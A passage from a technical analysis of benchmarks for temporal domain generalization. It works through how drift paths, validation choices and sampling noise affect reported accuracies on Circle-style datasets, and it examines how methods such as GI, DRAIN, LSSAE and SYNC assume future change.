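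Pooled training does worse, misclassifying 29.2 percent of points on average. Each point's most common label across the 15 source domains is its label in domain 8, the middle of the sequence, so the pooled classifier learns the line of domain 8. By the test period, that line is 39 to 66 degrees out of date. Adding older domains would increase the error because the middle of the sequence would move further into the past.

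An extrapolator that keeps turning the line of domain 15 makes no errors if it uses the exact rate. If its estimate is off by 0.5 degrees per domain, the error in the line's angle grows from 3 degrees at domain 21 to 7.5 degrees at domain 30, for an average error rate of 2.9 percent. Any estimate between 0 and 6 degrees per domain gives a lower error rate than leaving the line unchanged.

With 100 points per domain, the points closest to the boundary determine its angle to within about 1.3 degrees. A learner that fits a straight line through 15 such angles can estimate the boundary's rate of rotation to within about 0.1 degrees. This precision depends on knowing in advance that the boundary is straight and turns at a constant speed. A general neural network doesn't have these assumptions built in, so its errors can be far larger on the same data.

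### Where a jump falls

In the abrupt case, the line stays still, turns by 60 degrees at once, and then stays still again. If the turn happens at domain 26, every predictor that learned the old rule misclassifies 33.3 percent of points from then on. The source domains contain no sign of the turn, so the pooled classifier, the classifier from domain 15 and the extrapolator have the same error rate in every test domain, averaging 16.7 percent over the ten. This kind of benchmark therefore cannot show which of the three strategies is better.

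If the jump happens anywhere from domain 16 to domain 21, all ten test domains follow the new rule and no source domain does. The average error then doubles to 33.3 percent, even though the jump is the same size.

The contrast is even sharper when a jump within the source period moves by one domain. If the jump happens at domain 8, seven source domains follow the old rule and eight follow the new one. The majority label is then the new one everywhere, so the pooled classifier has an error of 0 percent on the test domains. If the jump happens at domain 9, the majority is reversed and the error is 33.3 percent. The classifier from domain 15 has an error of 0 percent in both cases.

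This threshold would be less sharp in real training. In the disputed region, the labels split 53 to 47 in favour of the majority rule, so a flexible classifier trained on a finite sample would probably learn a patchwork of the two rules there. Standard loss functions also penalize confident mistakes, which can move a straight boundary to a position between the old and new lines. Pooled training still does better the earlier the jump occurs in the source period.

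Extrapolation can turn a harmless jump into a large error. If the jump is at domain 8 and the learner fits a least-squares line to the angles of all 15 source domains, the fitted rate is 6 degrees per domain. The learner then keeps rotating its boundary after the true boundary has stopped moving, and its average error on the test domains is 42.8 percent, close to the 50 percent it would get by guessing. Extrapolating from only the last two source domains avoids this mistake because they have the same angle, which gives a rate of zero.

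### Irregular movement

Using only the last two domains is the wrong choice when the line fluctuates. Suppose its angle in each domain is drawn independently from a normal distribution with a fixed mean and a standard deviation of 20 degrees. Even a classifier set to the exact mean angle then has an expected error of 8.9 percent on the next domain, because the new deviation is unpredictable.

A classifier that uses the last domain's rule has an expected error of 12.5 percent. Its error comes from the difference between the old domain's deviation and the new one's, which is on average √2 times as large as a single deviation. An extrapolator that draws a line through the last two angles counts the latest deviation twice and the one before it once, and the new domain adds its own. Their combined effect is on average √6 times as large as a single deviation, which raises the expected error to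 21.7 percent. The extrapolator quickly gets worse further ahead, and by domain 21 it does no better than guessing.

The ranking of the methods changes if the fluctuations accumulate. In a random walk with steps of the same 20 degrees, reusing the last domain's rule gives an expected error of 8.9 percent one step ahead, while extending the line through the last two angles gives 12.5 percent. Averaging all 15 source angles, which almost matched the known mean under independent draws, gives 20.8 percent. If a dataset is described only as "irregular", readers can't tell which of these results to expect.

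The table compares average errors, in percent, over test domains 21 to 30. The extrapolator here is the least-squares line through all 15 source angles. The last two rows are expected values.

| Drift path | Pooled training | Rule of domain 15 | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady turn of 3° per domain | 29.2 | 17.5 | 0 |
| 60° jump at domain 8 | 0 | 0 | 42.8 |
| 60° jump at domain 9 | 33.3 | 0 | 40.6 |
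| 60° jump at domain 26 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Independent fluctuations of 20° | 9.3 | 12.5 | 13.1 |
| Random walk with steps of 20° | about 34 | about 28 | about 39 |

The best strategy depends on the drift path. Extrapolation is best under the steady turn and worst under a jump in the source period. Apart from ties, pooled training is best only when the fluctuations are independent. Every row uses the same strategies, inputs, boundary shape and division into source and target domains. A high score on one drift path is therefore a poor guide to performance on another, even when both paths have the same name, as the jumps at domains 8 and 9 do.

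## How the tests are split, scored and read

A published score is affected by sampling noise and by the choice between competing models, unlike the error rates for the turning line, which came from geometry. Circle is a convenient example because it has only about 100 points per domain, few enough for chance to matter.

### From thirty domains to two numbers

Qin and colleagues put the domains in time order and use the first half for training, the next sixth for choosing a model and the last third for testing. In Circle, domains 1 to 15 are the source domains, 16 to 20 the validation domains and 21 to 30 the target domains. He and colleagues use the same proportions for all seven datasets in their main comparison.

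The researchers train a network on the source domains and use its accuracy on the validation domains to decide which version to keep. That version then classifies the points of each target domain. This gives ten accuracies, a₂₁ to a₃₀, from which He and colleagues compute two scores:

average accuracy = (a₂₁ + a₂₂ + … + a₃₀) / 10

worst-domain accuracy = min(a₂₁, a₂₂, …, a₃₀)

For SYNC, the method He and colleagues propose, the ten accuracies on Circle are 87, 95, 87, 94, 88, 84, 85, 80, 67 and 80 percent. Its average accuracy is 84.7 percent, and its worst-domain accuracy is 67 percent, on domain 29.

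Neither score preserves the order of the domains. SDE-EDG, another method in the same comparison, averages 81.5 percent on Circle, but it scores at least 93 percent in each of the first six target domains and at most 74 percent in each of the last four. Someone who plans to retrain a classifier often would care mainly about the first six, where the average understates the method's accuracy.

Splitting by time matters because a random split puts points from the same period into both training and test data. *TabReD* (2024), a benchmark of tabular datasets, compared three time-based splits with three random ones of the same sizes. The methods ranked differently on the two kinds of split, and gradient-boosted decision trees did relatively better on the random ones, possibly because they used information that leaked between periods.

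A list of target accuracies also can't show whether a method failed to learn the circle or learned it but failed to extrapolate. *Drift Happens* (2026) addresses this by holding back 30 percent of the data from each past period and measuring later decay against the accuracy on that held-back data. For later periods, it tests on all the data because the model wasn't trained on any of it. The same could be done for Circle by holding back 30 points from each source domain.

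Some evaluations test only the next domain. *Evolving Domain Generalization* (2022) uses a similar circle dataset with 30 domains, only one of which is the target. Zeng and colleagues likewise designed their method, DDA, for only the next domain, but He and colleagues test it on domains 6 to 15 steps after the last source domain.

### Choosing a model on nearer domains

In Circle, the validation domains lie 1 to 5 steps after the last source domain (3 on average), and the target domains lie 6 to 15 steps after it (10.5 on average). The researchers therefore choose a model by its short-range accuracy but report its long-range accuracy.

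This can lead to the wrong choice with the line that turns 3 degrees per domain. Suppose one candidate keeps the exact line of domain 15, while another turns its line at the right speed but is always 12 degrees off.

| Candidate | Validation accuracy, domains 16–20 | Test accuracy, domains 21–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact line of domain 15, never moved | 95.0% | 82.5% |
| Line that turns at the right speed, always 12° off | 93.3% | 93.3% |

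A researcher who selects by average validation accuracy would keep the first candidate, although the second is almost 11 percentage points more accurate on the test. The trend across the validation domains would be a better guide, because the first candidate's accuracy falls from 98.3 percent in domain 16 to 91.7 percent in domain 20, while the second's stays level. With only 100 data points per domain, though, noise could hide much of this trend.

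*Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) calls this problem validation bias and finds that it notably affects performance, especially for ensembles, which combine several models. According to the paper, this is because combining models reduces variance, which protects against poor training data but not against a biased choice of model.

One remedy is to make the validation distance resemble the test distance. A researcher could train the candidates on domains 1 to 10, compare them on domains 16 to 20, which are 6 to 10 steps ahead, and then retrain with the winning settings on domains 1 to 15. However, the candidates would have a third less training data during the comparison.

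Trying many candidates also inflates the best validation score. *Evolving Domain Generalization* tries 20 combinations of hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before training, for each method and dataset. If 20 candidates guessed at random on the 500 validation points of Circle, the best would score about 54 percent on average. This doesn't inflate the test score as long as nobody uses the target domains to choose a candidate.

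### Sampling error and the chance floor

If a classifier has a true accuracy p and a test contains n independent points, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a coin flip scored on 100 points, the standard error is √(0.25/100), or 5 percentage points. The lowest of ten such scores is on average about 1.54 standard errors below the true accuracy of 50 percent, so the expected worst-domain accuracy of a coin flip is about 42 percent. The following table applies the same calculation to classifiers that are equally accurate in all ten domains.

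| True accuracy in every domain | Standard error, one domain | Standard error, average of ten | Expected worst of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 points | 1.6 points | 42% |
| 80% | 4.0 points | 1.3 points | 74% |
| 90% | 3.0 points | 0.9 points | 85% |

A worst-domain accuracy of 74 percent on Circle can occur even when the model's true accuracy is 80 percent on every domain. Average accuracy is much more precise because it uses all 1,000 target points.

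The floor also depends on how many runs the researchers average before taking the minimum. Averaging three independent runs of coin flipping in each domain raises the expected worst score from 42 to about 46 percent. A method averaged over more runs can therefore appear more robust without being any better.

Chance matters far less in the larger datasets. Rotated MNIST has about 3,700 images per domain, so the standard error of an accuracy there is at most 0.8 points. It also has ten classes, so random guessing is right about 10 percent of the time instead of 50. The overall score used by He and colleagues averages worst-domain accuracies over several datasets, so it mixes numbers with very different amounts of noise.

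In the summary for Circle, 14 of the 21 methods have a worst-domain accuracy of either 41.7 or 42.0 percent. The 42.0 percent listed for LSSAE, the method of Qin and colleagues, is probably a mistake, because the lowest of its ten listed domain accuracies is 46.5 percent. The other 13 methods perform at chance level in their worst domain, so differences between them on this measure are meaningless.

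### Why so many scores are identical

The methods at the floor are probably not guessing at random, because random guesses would give each method different scores. He et al. list each method's accuracy in every target domain of Circle. Pooled training (listed as ERM) and four other methods that ignore the order of the domains (Mixup, MLDG, RSC and Fish) have exactly the same scores and ± values in domains 25 to 30.

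The simplest explanation is that all five methods predict a single class for every point there, so the score is the share of points in that class, however the method was trained. This is plausible for a classifier that learned its boundary in the right half of the plane and has to label points far to the left. It also explains why the worst score is so close to that of a coin flip. If each point is equally likely to fall in either class, the class shares vary from domain to domain exactly as scores from coin flips would.

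Four other methods, GI, IIB, iDAG and DDA, share a second set of scores in domains 26 to 30. If they also predict a single class, the two sets should match, but they differ by up to 3.8 points. This suggests that the table combines runs on different test samples. It certainly combines runs from different papers, since 12 of its 21 rows, including those of the first five methods, also appear in the 2022 paper by Qin and colleagues.

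The numbers fit even better with another explanation, that the programs used the same test points but averaged the results differently. A program usually processes test data in batches. Qin and colleagues list a batch size of 24 for Circle, which divides 100 points into four full batches and a last one of 4. If the program averages the accuracies of the five batches, each point in the last batch counts six times as much as any other point.

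Let C be the number of correct predictions among all 100 points, and e the number among the last four. The average of the five batch accuracies is then

(C + 5e) / 120

Over three runs that shuffle the points differently, the mean is (3C + 5E)/360, where E is the total number of correct predictions in the three small batches. E must be a whole number from 0 to 12. The table below gives the value of E that would produce the first set of scores, using C from the second set. It starts at domain 23 because some methods in each group already agree there.

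| Domain | Mixup, RSC and Fish | iDAG and DDA | E needed to reconcile them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 49.4 | 51.0 | 5 |
| 24 | 43.6 | 44.0 | 5 |
| 25 | 56.9 | 55.0 | 8 |
| 26 | 47.8 | 49.0 | 5 |
| 27 | 41.9 | 42.0 | 5 |
| 28 | 41.7 | 45.0 | 3 |
| 29 | 54.2 | 55.0 | 6 |
| 30 | 47.8 | 44.0 | 8 |

All eight values are whole numbers in the permitted range. If the scores were unrelated, each value would have had only about a one-in-five chance of being whole. The reconstruction is still inferred from printed figures, and only the original code could confirm it. If it is right, the two groups made the same predictions in these domains, and differences of up to 3.8 points come from the averaging alone.

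The scores listed for DRAIN, another method for evolving domains, are exactly 3.0 points above those of iDAG and DDA in each of these eight domains. Separate measurements would rarely produce such a constant gap, so a processing or copying error seems more likely.

### One drift path and many seeds

A training seed is a number that fixes the random choices made during training, such as the network's initial weights. Researchers often train a method with several seeds and report the mean score and its spread. *Evolving Domain Generalization*, for example, uses five seeds for each combination of hyperparameters. Because every run uses the same drift path, the spread shows how much the result depends on those random choices but not how much it depends on the path.

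As a simplified model, the variance of a method's mean score around its expected score for that type of drift has three parts:

variance = σ²(path) + σ²(points) + σ²(seed) / S

The first part comes from drawing one drift path out of many, the second from drawing a finite number of points, and the third from training. S is the number of seeds. More seeds reduce only the third part, and an error bar calculated from them leaves out the other two. The third part is not always small, however. *TabReD* found that scores generally vary more between random initializations on time-based splits than on random splits.

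The jump at domain 8 or 9 in the previous section is an extreme case. Running a thousand seeds on the path where pooled training made no errors would give a tiny error bar, yet moving the jump by one domain would overturn the result.

Irregular drift has the same problem in a milder form. When the angle of the line fluctuates independently with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, the average score of even a classifier set to the exact mean angle varies between paths with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. This variation remains with unlimited test points and no training. It is larger in a random walk, where one big step shifts the boundary in every later domain.

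A researcher who has compute for 20 training runs per method should therefore use 20 drift paths with one seed each, rather than one path with 20 seeds. All methods should run on the same 20 paths, so that an easy or difficult path affects them equally.

In the Circle rows for DDA and DRAIN, all 20 ± values are multiples of 0.71 after rounding, as they would be if each were the standard deviation of two whole-number scores. But five of the DDA values imply two scores that differ by an odd number, so their mean would end in .5. The reported scores in that row are all whole numbers, so they must be either rounded means or something other than the mean of those two runs.

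### Five reference predictors

An accuracy of 60 percent can be good or bad, depending on the class proportions and the drift path. Comparing it with the scores of five simple predictors would make it interpretable.

| Reference predictor | How it works on a moving circle | What a comparison with it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Constant class | always predicts the most common class in the source domains | whether the method learned anything beyond the class proportions |
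| Last domain | fits a circle to domain 15 and leaves it there | whether the method anticipates change at all |
| Pooled | fits one classifier to domains 1 to 15 together | whether using the order of the domains helps |
| Linear extrapolation | estimates how the centre and radius change and continues the trend | whether a complex method is better than a straight line |
| True rule | uses the actual circle of each target domain | how much accuracy is possible |

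Of these five, the Circle comparison by He and colleagues includes only pooled training, alongside 19 other rivals to SYNC.

Results on Circle-C show why the table should include a constant-class baseline. Qin and colleagues report identical scores for nine methods in domains 25 to 30, averaging 32 percent. If these methods all predict one class, always predicting the other would score about 68 percent. LSSAE averages 36 percent in the same domains, which is the best result in the table but still well below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. The 68 percent is not a fair target for a method that never sees the target labels, because choosing the better class requires them. It does show that LSSAE's higher score is no evidence that it tracked the drift into these domains.

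When the inputs move, a single domain may cover only a short arc of the circle, so fitting a separate circle to each domain for linear extrapolation would give erratic centres and radii. Fitting all source domains at once, with x₀, y₀ and r each changing linearly with time, is more stable and leaves six numbers to estimate from 1,500 points. Because this predictor assumes a circular boundary from the start, a neural network that comes close to it has done well. A network that falls far behind has failed to learn a pattern that the source data could have revealed.

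The true rule should score 100 percent on any of these circle datasets, so a lower score would indicate label noise or a programming error. Under noisy drift, even the best possible forecast makes errors, as the previous section showed, so a results table should include that forecast's score as well as the true rule's. That is possible only if the researcher publishes the formula behind the fluctuations.

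## What each method assumes about future change

A method for evolving domains has no target labels, so it needs an assumption about how the labelling rule will change. That assumption is built into the objective the method minimizes on the source domains and the step that produces predictions for a later domain. We can use these two parts to work out how slow change, a jump or irregular noise should affect the method. These expectations are inferred from the published formulas, not measured.

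### One rule for all domains

Pooled training applies the same function f(x) in every future domain. As the turning line example showed, this works well under independent fluctuations but poorly under slow drift. After a jump, how well it works depends on how many source domains follow the new rule.

Invariance methods also produce a single f(x), but they use the domain numbers during training. IRM (invariant risk minimization) looks for features of the input on which one classifier is optimal in every source domain. CORAL (correlation alignment) trains a network so that its features have similar statistics in every domain. The assumption is that whatever held in all past domains will also hold in new ones.

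This assumption can fail completely when the class boundary moves. Suppose the inputs are always spread evenly over the unit square, and the boundary is a circle of radius 0.2 whose centre starts at a horizontal position of 0.20 in domain 1 and moves right by 0.02 per domain. A lens-shaped region covering 2.4 percent of the square lies inside the circle in all 15 source domains. An invariance method should favour the points in this region, because no others stay inside the circle throughout. By domain 21 the circle has moved past the whole region, so these points belong to the other class in every target domain.

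Invariance should work better under independent fluctuations, where the stable region does not move. After a jump within the source period, it should keep only what the old and new rules share, even though only the new rule still applies.

### The price of ignoring the domain

Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, prove that any method that predicts from x alone is suboptimal when the best classifier changes substantially with the domain. They compare it with a classifier that also receives metadata M, which is partial information about the domain, such as a description of the person who supplied the labels. Their theorem has two conditions:

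- For every input and every value of M, the most likely label is more probable than the runner-up by at least γ.
- For a random input and two independent draws of M, the two best labels differ with probability at least ε.

Let R(x) be the lowest possible error rate without metadata and R(x, M) the lowest possible rate with it. Then

R(x) − R(x, M) ≥ γε / 2

A classifier without metadata gives the same answer to an input in every domain, so whenever two domains require different answers, it disagrees with at least one of them. It therefore disagrees with the best domain-specific answer at least ε/2 of the time, and each disagreement raises the probability of an error by at least γ.

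In the example of the line that turns 3 degrees per domain, every point has a definite label, so γ = 1. If M is the domain number, two domains drawn at random from the 15 source domains disagree on 8.3 percent of points on average. The theorem then guarantees that pooled training has an error rate of at least 4.1 percent on domains from this period. The actual rate is 6.2 percent.

On the later target domains, however, the pooled error was 29.2 percent. The theorem doesn't cover this much larger loss, because it assumes that training and test domains are drawn independently from the same population. It also compares the best possible classifiers, so it doesn't guarantee that a network given the domain number will learn the better one.

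Zhu and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which one function of x is optimal in every domain. Metadata then cannot lower the best achievable error, but they can still help a model that is too simple to represent that function. The original Circle dataset is an example because its circle is fixed.

The gains vary widely across the experiments. In a sentiment dataset whose annotators often disagree, adding the annotator's demographic profile to each sentence raised accuracy from 49.1 to 90.5 percent, while IRM and CORAL scored about 48 percent. For product reviews, adding 20 other reviews by the same person raised accuracy only from 72.2 to 73.4 percent. The first gain is surprisingly large for information such as age and the region where someone grew up, so it is probably unwise to expect a similar gain elsewhere.

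### A classifier that changes smoothly with time

For drifting data, the obvious metadata is the time t. A network F(x, t) that takes both as inputs can have a different boundary in each domain, but fitting it to domains 1 to 15 does not determine its boundary at t = 21.

*Training for the Future* (Nasery, Thakur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no label. One feature agrees with the label 60 percent of the time at t = 0, 70 percent at t = 1 and 80 percent at t = 2. A second always agrees 60 percent of the time. Each of the others agrees 99 percent of the time at a single moment and is useless at all other times. An ordinary network with time as an input learned to switch between these short-lived features. It was 99 percent accurate on the training data but 49.5 percent accurate at t = 3.

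Their method, GI (gradient interpolation), adds a second term to the loss:

ℓ(y; F(x, t)) + λ · max ℓ(y; F(x, t − δ) + δ · ∂F(x, t − δ)/∂t)

Here ℓ is the ordinary prediction loss and λ sets the weight of the second term. That term takes the network's output at a nearby time t − δ, extends it to t in a straight line using the output's rate of change, and penalizes errors when the extended output is used to predict the label y. The training algorithm searches for the δ between −Δ and Δ that makes this penalty largest. To predict, GI evaluates F(x, t) at the future time.

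On the feature example, GI reached 70.9 percent at t = 3. Nasery and colleagues suggest that doing better may be difficult without future data. That seems too pessimistic, because the first feature alone would give 90 percent if its steady rise continued, as it does in their formula.

The loss makes the network's output roughly linear in time, which is harmless over short distances but not over long ones. Suppose the output for the sliding circle is

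F = r² − (x − x₀)² − (y − y₀)²

which is positive inside the circle. If x₀ moves by v per domain and we extend F in a straight line over n domains, the new circle has the correct centre, but its squared radius is r² + v²n² instead of r². The table uses the values from the sliding-circle example, starting at domain 15.

| Domains ahead | Radius after linear extension (true value 0.200) | Points misclassified | Points misclassified if the circle stays put |
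|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.201 | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 6 | 0.233 | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 0.283 | 12.6% | 15.3% |

Linear extension removes almost all of the error one domain ahead, but ten domains ahead it is hardly better than doing nothing. A trained GI network need not be exactly linear, so this is only an illustration. This pattern does fit the method's intended use, since Nasery and colleagues assume limited drift, expect frequent retraining and test only on the next period.

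GI first trains on all source domains, then applies the new loss to only the last few (two in the reported experiments). A jump well before the end should therefore do little damage, because the last two domains follow the same rule and give a rate of change near zero. A jump between those two would look like rapid movement. Independent fluctuations would too, so they should also be harmful, as they were for the extrapolator that used only the last two angles.

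On the rotating crescents described earlier, most of GI's improvement over pooled training came from making the network depend on time rather than from its special loss. Pooled training had an error of 22.4 percent, a network with GI's time-dependent design but the ordinary loss had 4.1 percent, and GI had 3.5 percent. The special loss mattered more on rotated digits, where it reduced the error from 10.3 to 7.7 percent.

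### Forecasting weights, data or trajectories

*Temporal Domain Generalization with Drift-Aware Dynamic Neural Networks* (Bai, Ling and Zhao, 2022) presents DRAIN, which forecasts a classifier's weights. It uses a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward. At each source domain, this network produces a compact description of a classifier, and a decoder expands it into a full set of weights ωₛ. Training adjusts the whole system so that these weights classify the domain's examples correctly. An encoder then compresses ωₛ and passes the result to the next step. After the last source domain, one more step produces ω for the next domain without any data from it.

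To limit forgetting, DRAIN adds earlier weights to the new ones:

ωₛ + λ · (ωₛ₋τ + … + ωₛ₋₁)

where τ is the number of past domains included. Removing this connection raised the error on the rotating crescents from 3.2 to 7.1 percent. Its effect should depend on the drift path. Under independent fluctuations it averages out some of the noise, whereas under steady movement it pulls the classifier back towards old positions, unless the recurrent network learns to compensate.

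The recurrent network has only 14 transitions to learn the pattern from. If one of them is a jump, the network has a single example of a jump and no basis for predicting another. Forecasting domain 30 would also require 15 steps in a row, each starting from the previous step's output, so errors can build up. Bai and colleagues define the task as predicting one future domain and test it that way.

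The DRAIN paper also includes a theorem that ranks DRAIN's error strictly below that of a classifier fine-tuned on each new domain, and the fine-tuned classifier's error below that of pooled training. This can't hold for every drift path. If the rule jumps once in the source period and then stays the same, a classifier adapted to the last domain can have zero error, so DRAIN's error can't be strictly lower. The ranking also fails on a dataset of online news in the paper's own experiments, where pooled training had an error of 33.8 percent and DRAIN had 38.3 percent. The paper attributes this to the lack of strong concept drift.

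Zeng and colleagues' method, DDA, forecasts future data. It learns a transformation from past domains and, according to He and colleagues, uses it to simulate the unseen target data. A classifier trained on the simulated data can then have a decision boundary that differs from those of all past domains.

A method that learns a single transformation and applies it to the labelled points should work very well when that transformation describes every step, as with a line that rotates through a round cloud of points. It is less suited to a circle that slides across stationary inputs. Moving the labelled points to the right moves the circle correctly, but it also pushes some points out of the square input region and leaves an empty strip on the left. A jump followed by stability should cause few problems if the method learns that nothing changed in the latest step. When the movement is irregular,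 there is no single transformation for the method to learn.

SDE-EDG describes change in continuous time with stochastic differential equations. The general form of such an equation is

dz = f(z, t) dt + g(z, t) dW

where z is the state that changes, f its expected direction and speed, and dW a small random push whose size g controls. He and colleagues say only that SDE-EDG learns continuous trajectories this way, but the form of the equation already suggests where it should work. Slow drift corresponds to f. In the absence of a force pulling z back, the random pushes accumulate, as in a random walk. Independent fluctuations around a fixed mean require a very strong pull towards that mean. A sudden jump fits badly, because solutions of this equation are continuous, so the model can only approximate the jump by a very steep movement.

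### LSSAE and its three codes

LSSAE, the method of Qin and colleagues, is an autoencoder. One part of it, the encoder, compresses each input into a short list of numbers called a code, and another part, the decoder, reconstructs the input from it. LSSAE has three codes:

- c is static and captures what stays the same about an input, such as which digit an image contains.
- wₜ evolves with time and captures changes in the inputs, such as the angle of the digits.
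- vₜ evolves with time and captures changes in the labels.

The decoder reconstructs the input from c and wₜ. The classifier predicts the label from c and vₜ. For each evolving code, LSSAE also trains a recurrent network (an LSTM) to predict a probability distribution for the code from its earlier values. In the formulas below, q is the distribution that an encoder computes for a code from the domain's data, and p is the code's distribution without access to that data. For the static code, p is a standard normal distribution.

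Ideally, one would choose the model that gives the observed inputs and labels the highest probability. Computing this probability requires summing over all possible codes, which is impractical. A general result helps:

log p(x, y) = KL(q, true distribution of the codes given the data) + ELBO

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative, so the remaining term, the evidence lower bound or ELBO, cannot exceed log p(x, y). It can be computed from samples, and raising it pushes up a guaranteed minimum for the quantity of interest. LSSAE maximizes

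Σₜ E[log p(xₜ | c, wₜ) + log p(yₜ | c, vₜ)]
− λ₁ · KL(q(c | x), p(c))
− λ₂ · Σₜ KL(q(wₜ | earlier w, xₜ), p(wₜ | earlier w))
− λ₃ · Σₜ KL(q(vₜ | earlier v, yₜ), p(vₜ | earlier v))

The first line rewards accurate reconstruction and classification. The last two penalize the difference between the code the encoder extracts from a domain and the code the forecasting network predicted for it, which is how LSSAE learns to forecast. When all three λ equal 1, the expression is the ELBO. Larger values give a looser lower bound, but smaller values are not guaranteed to give one.

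Qin and colleagues add a smoothness constraint, which limits how far the encoders' distributions may move between neighbouring domains:

|q(wₜ | …) − q(wₜ₋₁ | …)| ≤ α
|q(vₜ | …) − q(vₜ₋₁ | …)| ≤ α

The constraint set by α was added because training was unstable. On rotated digits, it reduced the variance of test accuracy over the last five rounds of training from 3.6 to 0.4 and raised accuracy by 0.9 points. But it also makes the method assume gradual drift. A value of α that permits a jump hardly constrains anything, and the same is true of the bound ε on the distance between neighbouring domains.

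LSSAE classifies inputs from a target domain by sampling vₜ from the forecasting network, computing c from each input, and passing both to the classifier. It doesn't use wₜ, the code for which Qin and colleagues have the clearest evidence of extrapolation. When they kept c fixed and let the forecasting network continue wₜ into future domains, the decoder generated the same digit at new angles, although with some distortion. This ability can help classification only indirectly, by keeping domain information out of c during training.

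### What the label code can represent

The task of following concept drift falls to vₜ, and there are reasons to doubt that it can do much. Qin and colleagues use a single linear layer as the classifier. If this layer receives c and vₜ side by side, as is usual, its score for one of two classes is

a · c(x) + b · vₜ + constant

Within a domain, b · vₜ is the same for every input, so the code raises or lowers the threshold for the class without changing how inputs rank. The regions that the classifier assigns to the class in different domains must therefore be nested.

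A circle with a changing radius satisfies this condition. A sliding circle does not, because it gains points at the front and loses others at the back, and neither does a complete reversal of the labels. This suggests another reason LSSAE has trouble with Sine-C, besides the lack of a continuous pattern. Even if vₜ followed the reversal perfectly, it could not reverse the classifier's answers. The moving inputs in Sine-C partly compensate for this, as they do for pooled training, but stationary inputs would not.

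The encoder for vₜ receives only the labels, so it can detect a change in the class proportions, the example Qin and colleagues give, but not a circle that moves while the proportions stay constant. The network can still learn to associate different values of vₜ with different positions in the sequence, because it is recurrent and is also trained on the classification loss. Giving this encoder the labels also creates a risk that vₜ will pass the correct answer to the classifier during training and then be useless in the target domains. The last KL term discourages this, since the forecasting network has no access to the label of an individual example.

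The only direct test of vₜ gives it weak support. On the electricity data, LSSAE scored 71.1 percent with its learned forecast for vₜ, 71.0 percent with a fixed uniform distribution, and 70.7 percent without vₜ. Forecasting therefore accounted for only 0.1 points of the 0.4-point gain.

These properties imply that LSSAE should follow slow drift if the drift is equivalent to a moving threshold. Otherwise, it should follow the drift only to the extent that the location of the inputs reveals the time. After a jump early in the source period, the forecasting network could learn that the new value persists, to the extent that the threshold can express it. Under irregular noise, drawing vₜ at random is a disadvantage. For the fluctuating line, even drawing from the correct distribution of angles would do no better on average than using the last source domain's rule, and would do worse than using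 the mean angle.

Qin and colleagues published a successor to LSSAE, MMD-LSAE, in 2023. Both are probabilistic models of covariate shift and concept drift, according to He and colleagues. MMD usually stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two samples, so the successor presumably changes how the model compares distributions. Their comparison also includes CTOT, a 2024 method by Jin and colleagues, but doesn't describe how it works, so it is unclear from the comparison alone what kind of drift should suit it.

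### SYNC and its causal factors

In SYNC, the problem is instead that a classifier may rely on features that merely accompany the label. One example is a set of traffic-camera images in which most vehicles appear by day. A model trained on these images can learn to predict "vehicle" whenever the picture is bright. He and colleagues call features like brightness spurious and those that determine the label causal.

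Both kinds can be static or dynamic, so SYNC assumes four groups of factors behind each input. The label depends only on the static causal factors, the dynamic causal factors and a drift factor, which represents changes in how the causal factors determine the label. This drift factor works much like vₜ in LSSAE. Its encoder receives labels, and a forecasting network learns to predict it. The complete objective is

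L = L_evolve + α₁ · L_MI + α₂ · L_causal

SYNC's L_evolve closely resembles LSSAE's objective, with the sign reversed because SYNC minimizes it. It has reconstruction and classification terms, plus KL terms for a static code, a dynamic code and the drift factor. The main difference is that SYNC's classifier also receives the dynamic code. L_evolve has no smoothness constraint.

L_MI is the mutual information between the static and dynamic codes, which measures how much information they share. It equals H(static) + H(dynamic) − H(static, dynamic), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is zero if the codes are independent, so minimizing it pushes the model to store each piece of information in only one of them.

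L_causal is meant to separate causal from spurious features. Small networks called maskers select a share of the features in each code, 60 percent in the published experiments, and treat them as causal. The loss then compares pairs of examples. Its static part takes an example from domain t and makes its static features more similar to those of an example from domain t − 1 with the same label, and less similar to those of examples with other labels. The dynamic part does the same within one domain, comparing dynamic features with static ones. For each pair with the same label, the model tries to increase

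log [e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ))]

where s⁺ is the similarity between the two examples, s⁻ runs over the similarities to examples with other labels, and τ controls how strongly the closest ones count. He and colleagues use this as a practical estimate of the mutual information between the features, given the label.

The paper proves that minimizing the full objective yields the optimal causal predictor for each time domain. The proof assumes that causal factors are more similar to one another than to spurious ones, a condition the paper describes as generally easy to meet. The proof covers what the model learns from its training domains, so it doesn't guarantee that forecasts will remain correct afterwards.

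The motivation also fits the circle datasets poorly. Both coordinates of a point determine whether it lies inside the circle, so neither plays the role that daylight plays in the traffic images. Any advantage SYNC has on these datasets probably has another source. He and colleagues tested the parts of the loss separately only on rotated digits, where adding L_causal raised average accuracy from 45.7 to 50.8 percent.

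A more likely source is the dynamic code. It depends on both the input and a hidden state, which is the memory that the recurrent encoder carries from one domain to the next. Unlike the threshold shift in LSSAE, the code can change how inputs rank, so SYNC can represent a sliding circle. SYNC should handle slow drift well if the hidden state keeps changing in the target domains as it did before.

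A jump in the source period creates contradictory pairs for the static part of L_causal, because points in the disputed region have one label before the jump and another after it. This affects only one of 14 transitions, and the weight α₂ is 0.02 for Circle, so the damage should be small. But neither the objective nor the forecasts contain any information about a jump in the target period. Under independent fluctuations, features that stay useful in every domain should help, but the drift factor is again a random draw, which has the same disadvantage as in LSSAE.

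### Different information at test time

In their published algorithms, LSSAE and SYNC use different information to classify target data. LSSAE draws one label code per domain from the forecasting network and computes everything else from the single input it is classifying, so inputs from earlier target domains have no influence. LSSAE's pseudocode starts the sequence of codes from zero and doesn't mention the source and validation periods, but the network must run through those periods first for the code to describe domain 21.

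SYNC keeps a store of hidden states, initially those from the last source domain. For each target input, the algorithm carries out these steps:

1. Pick a hidden state at random from the store.
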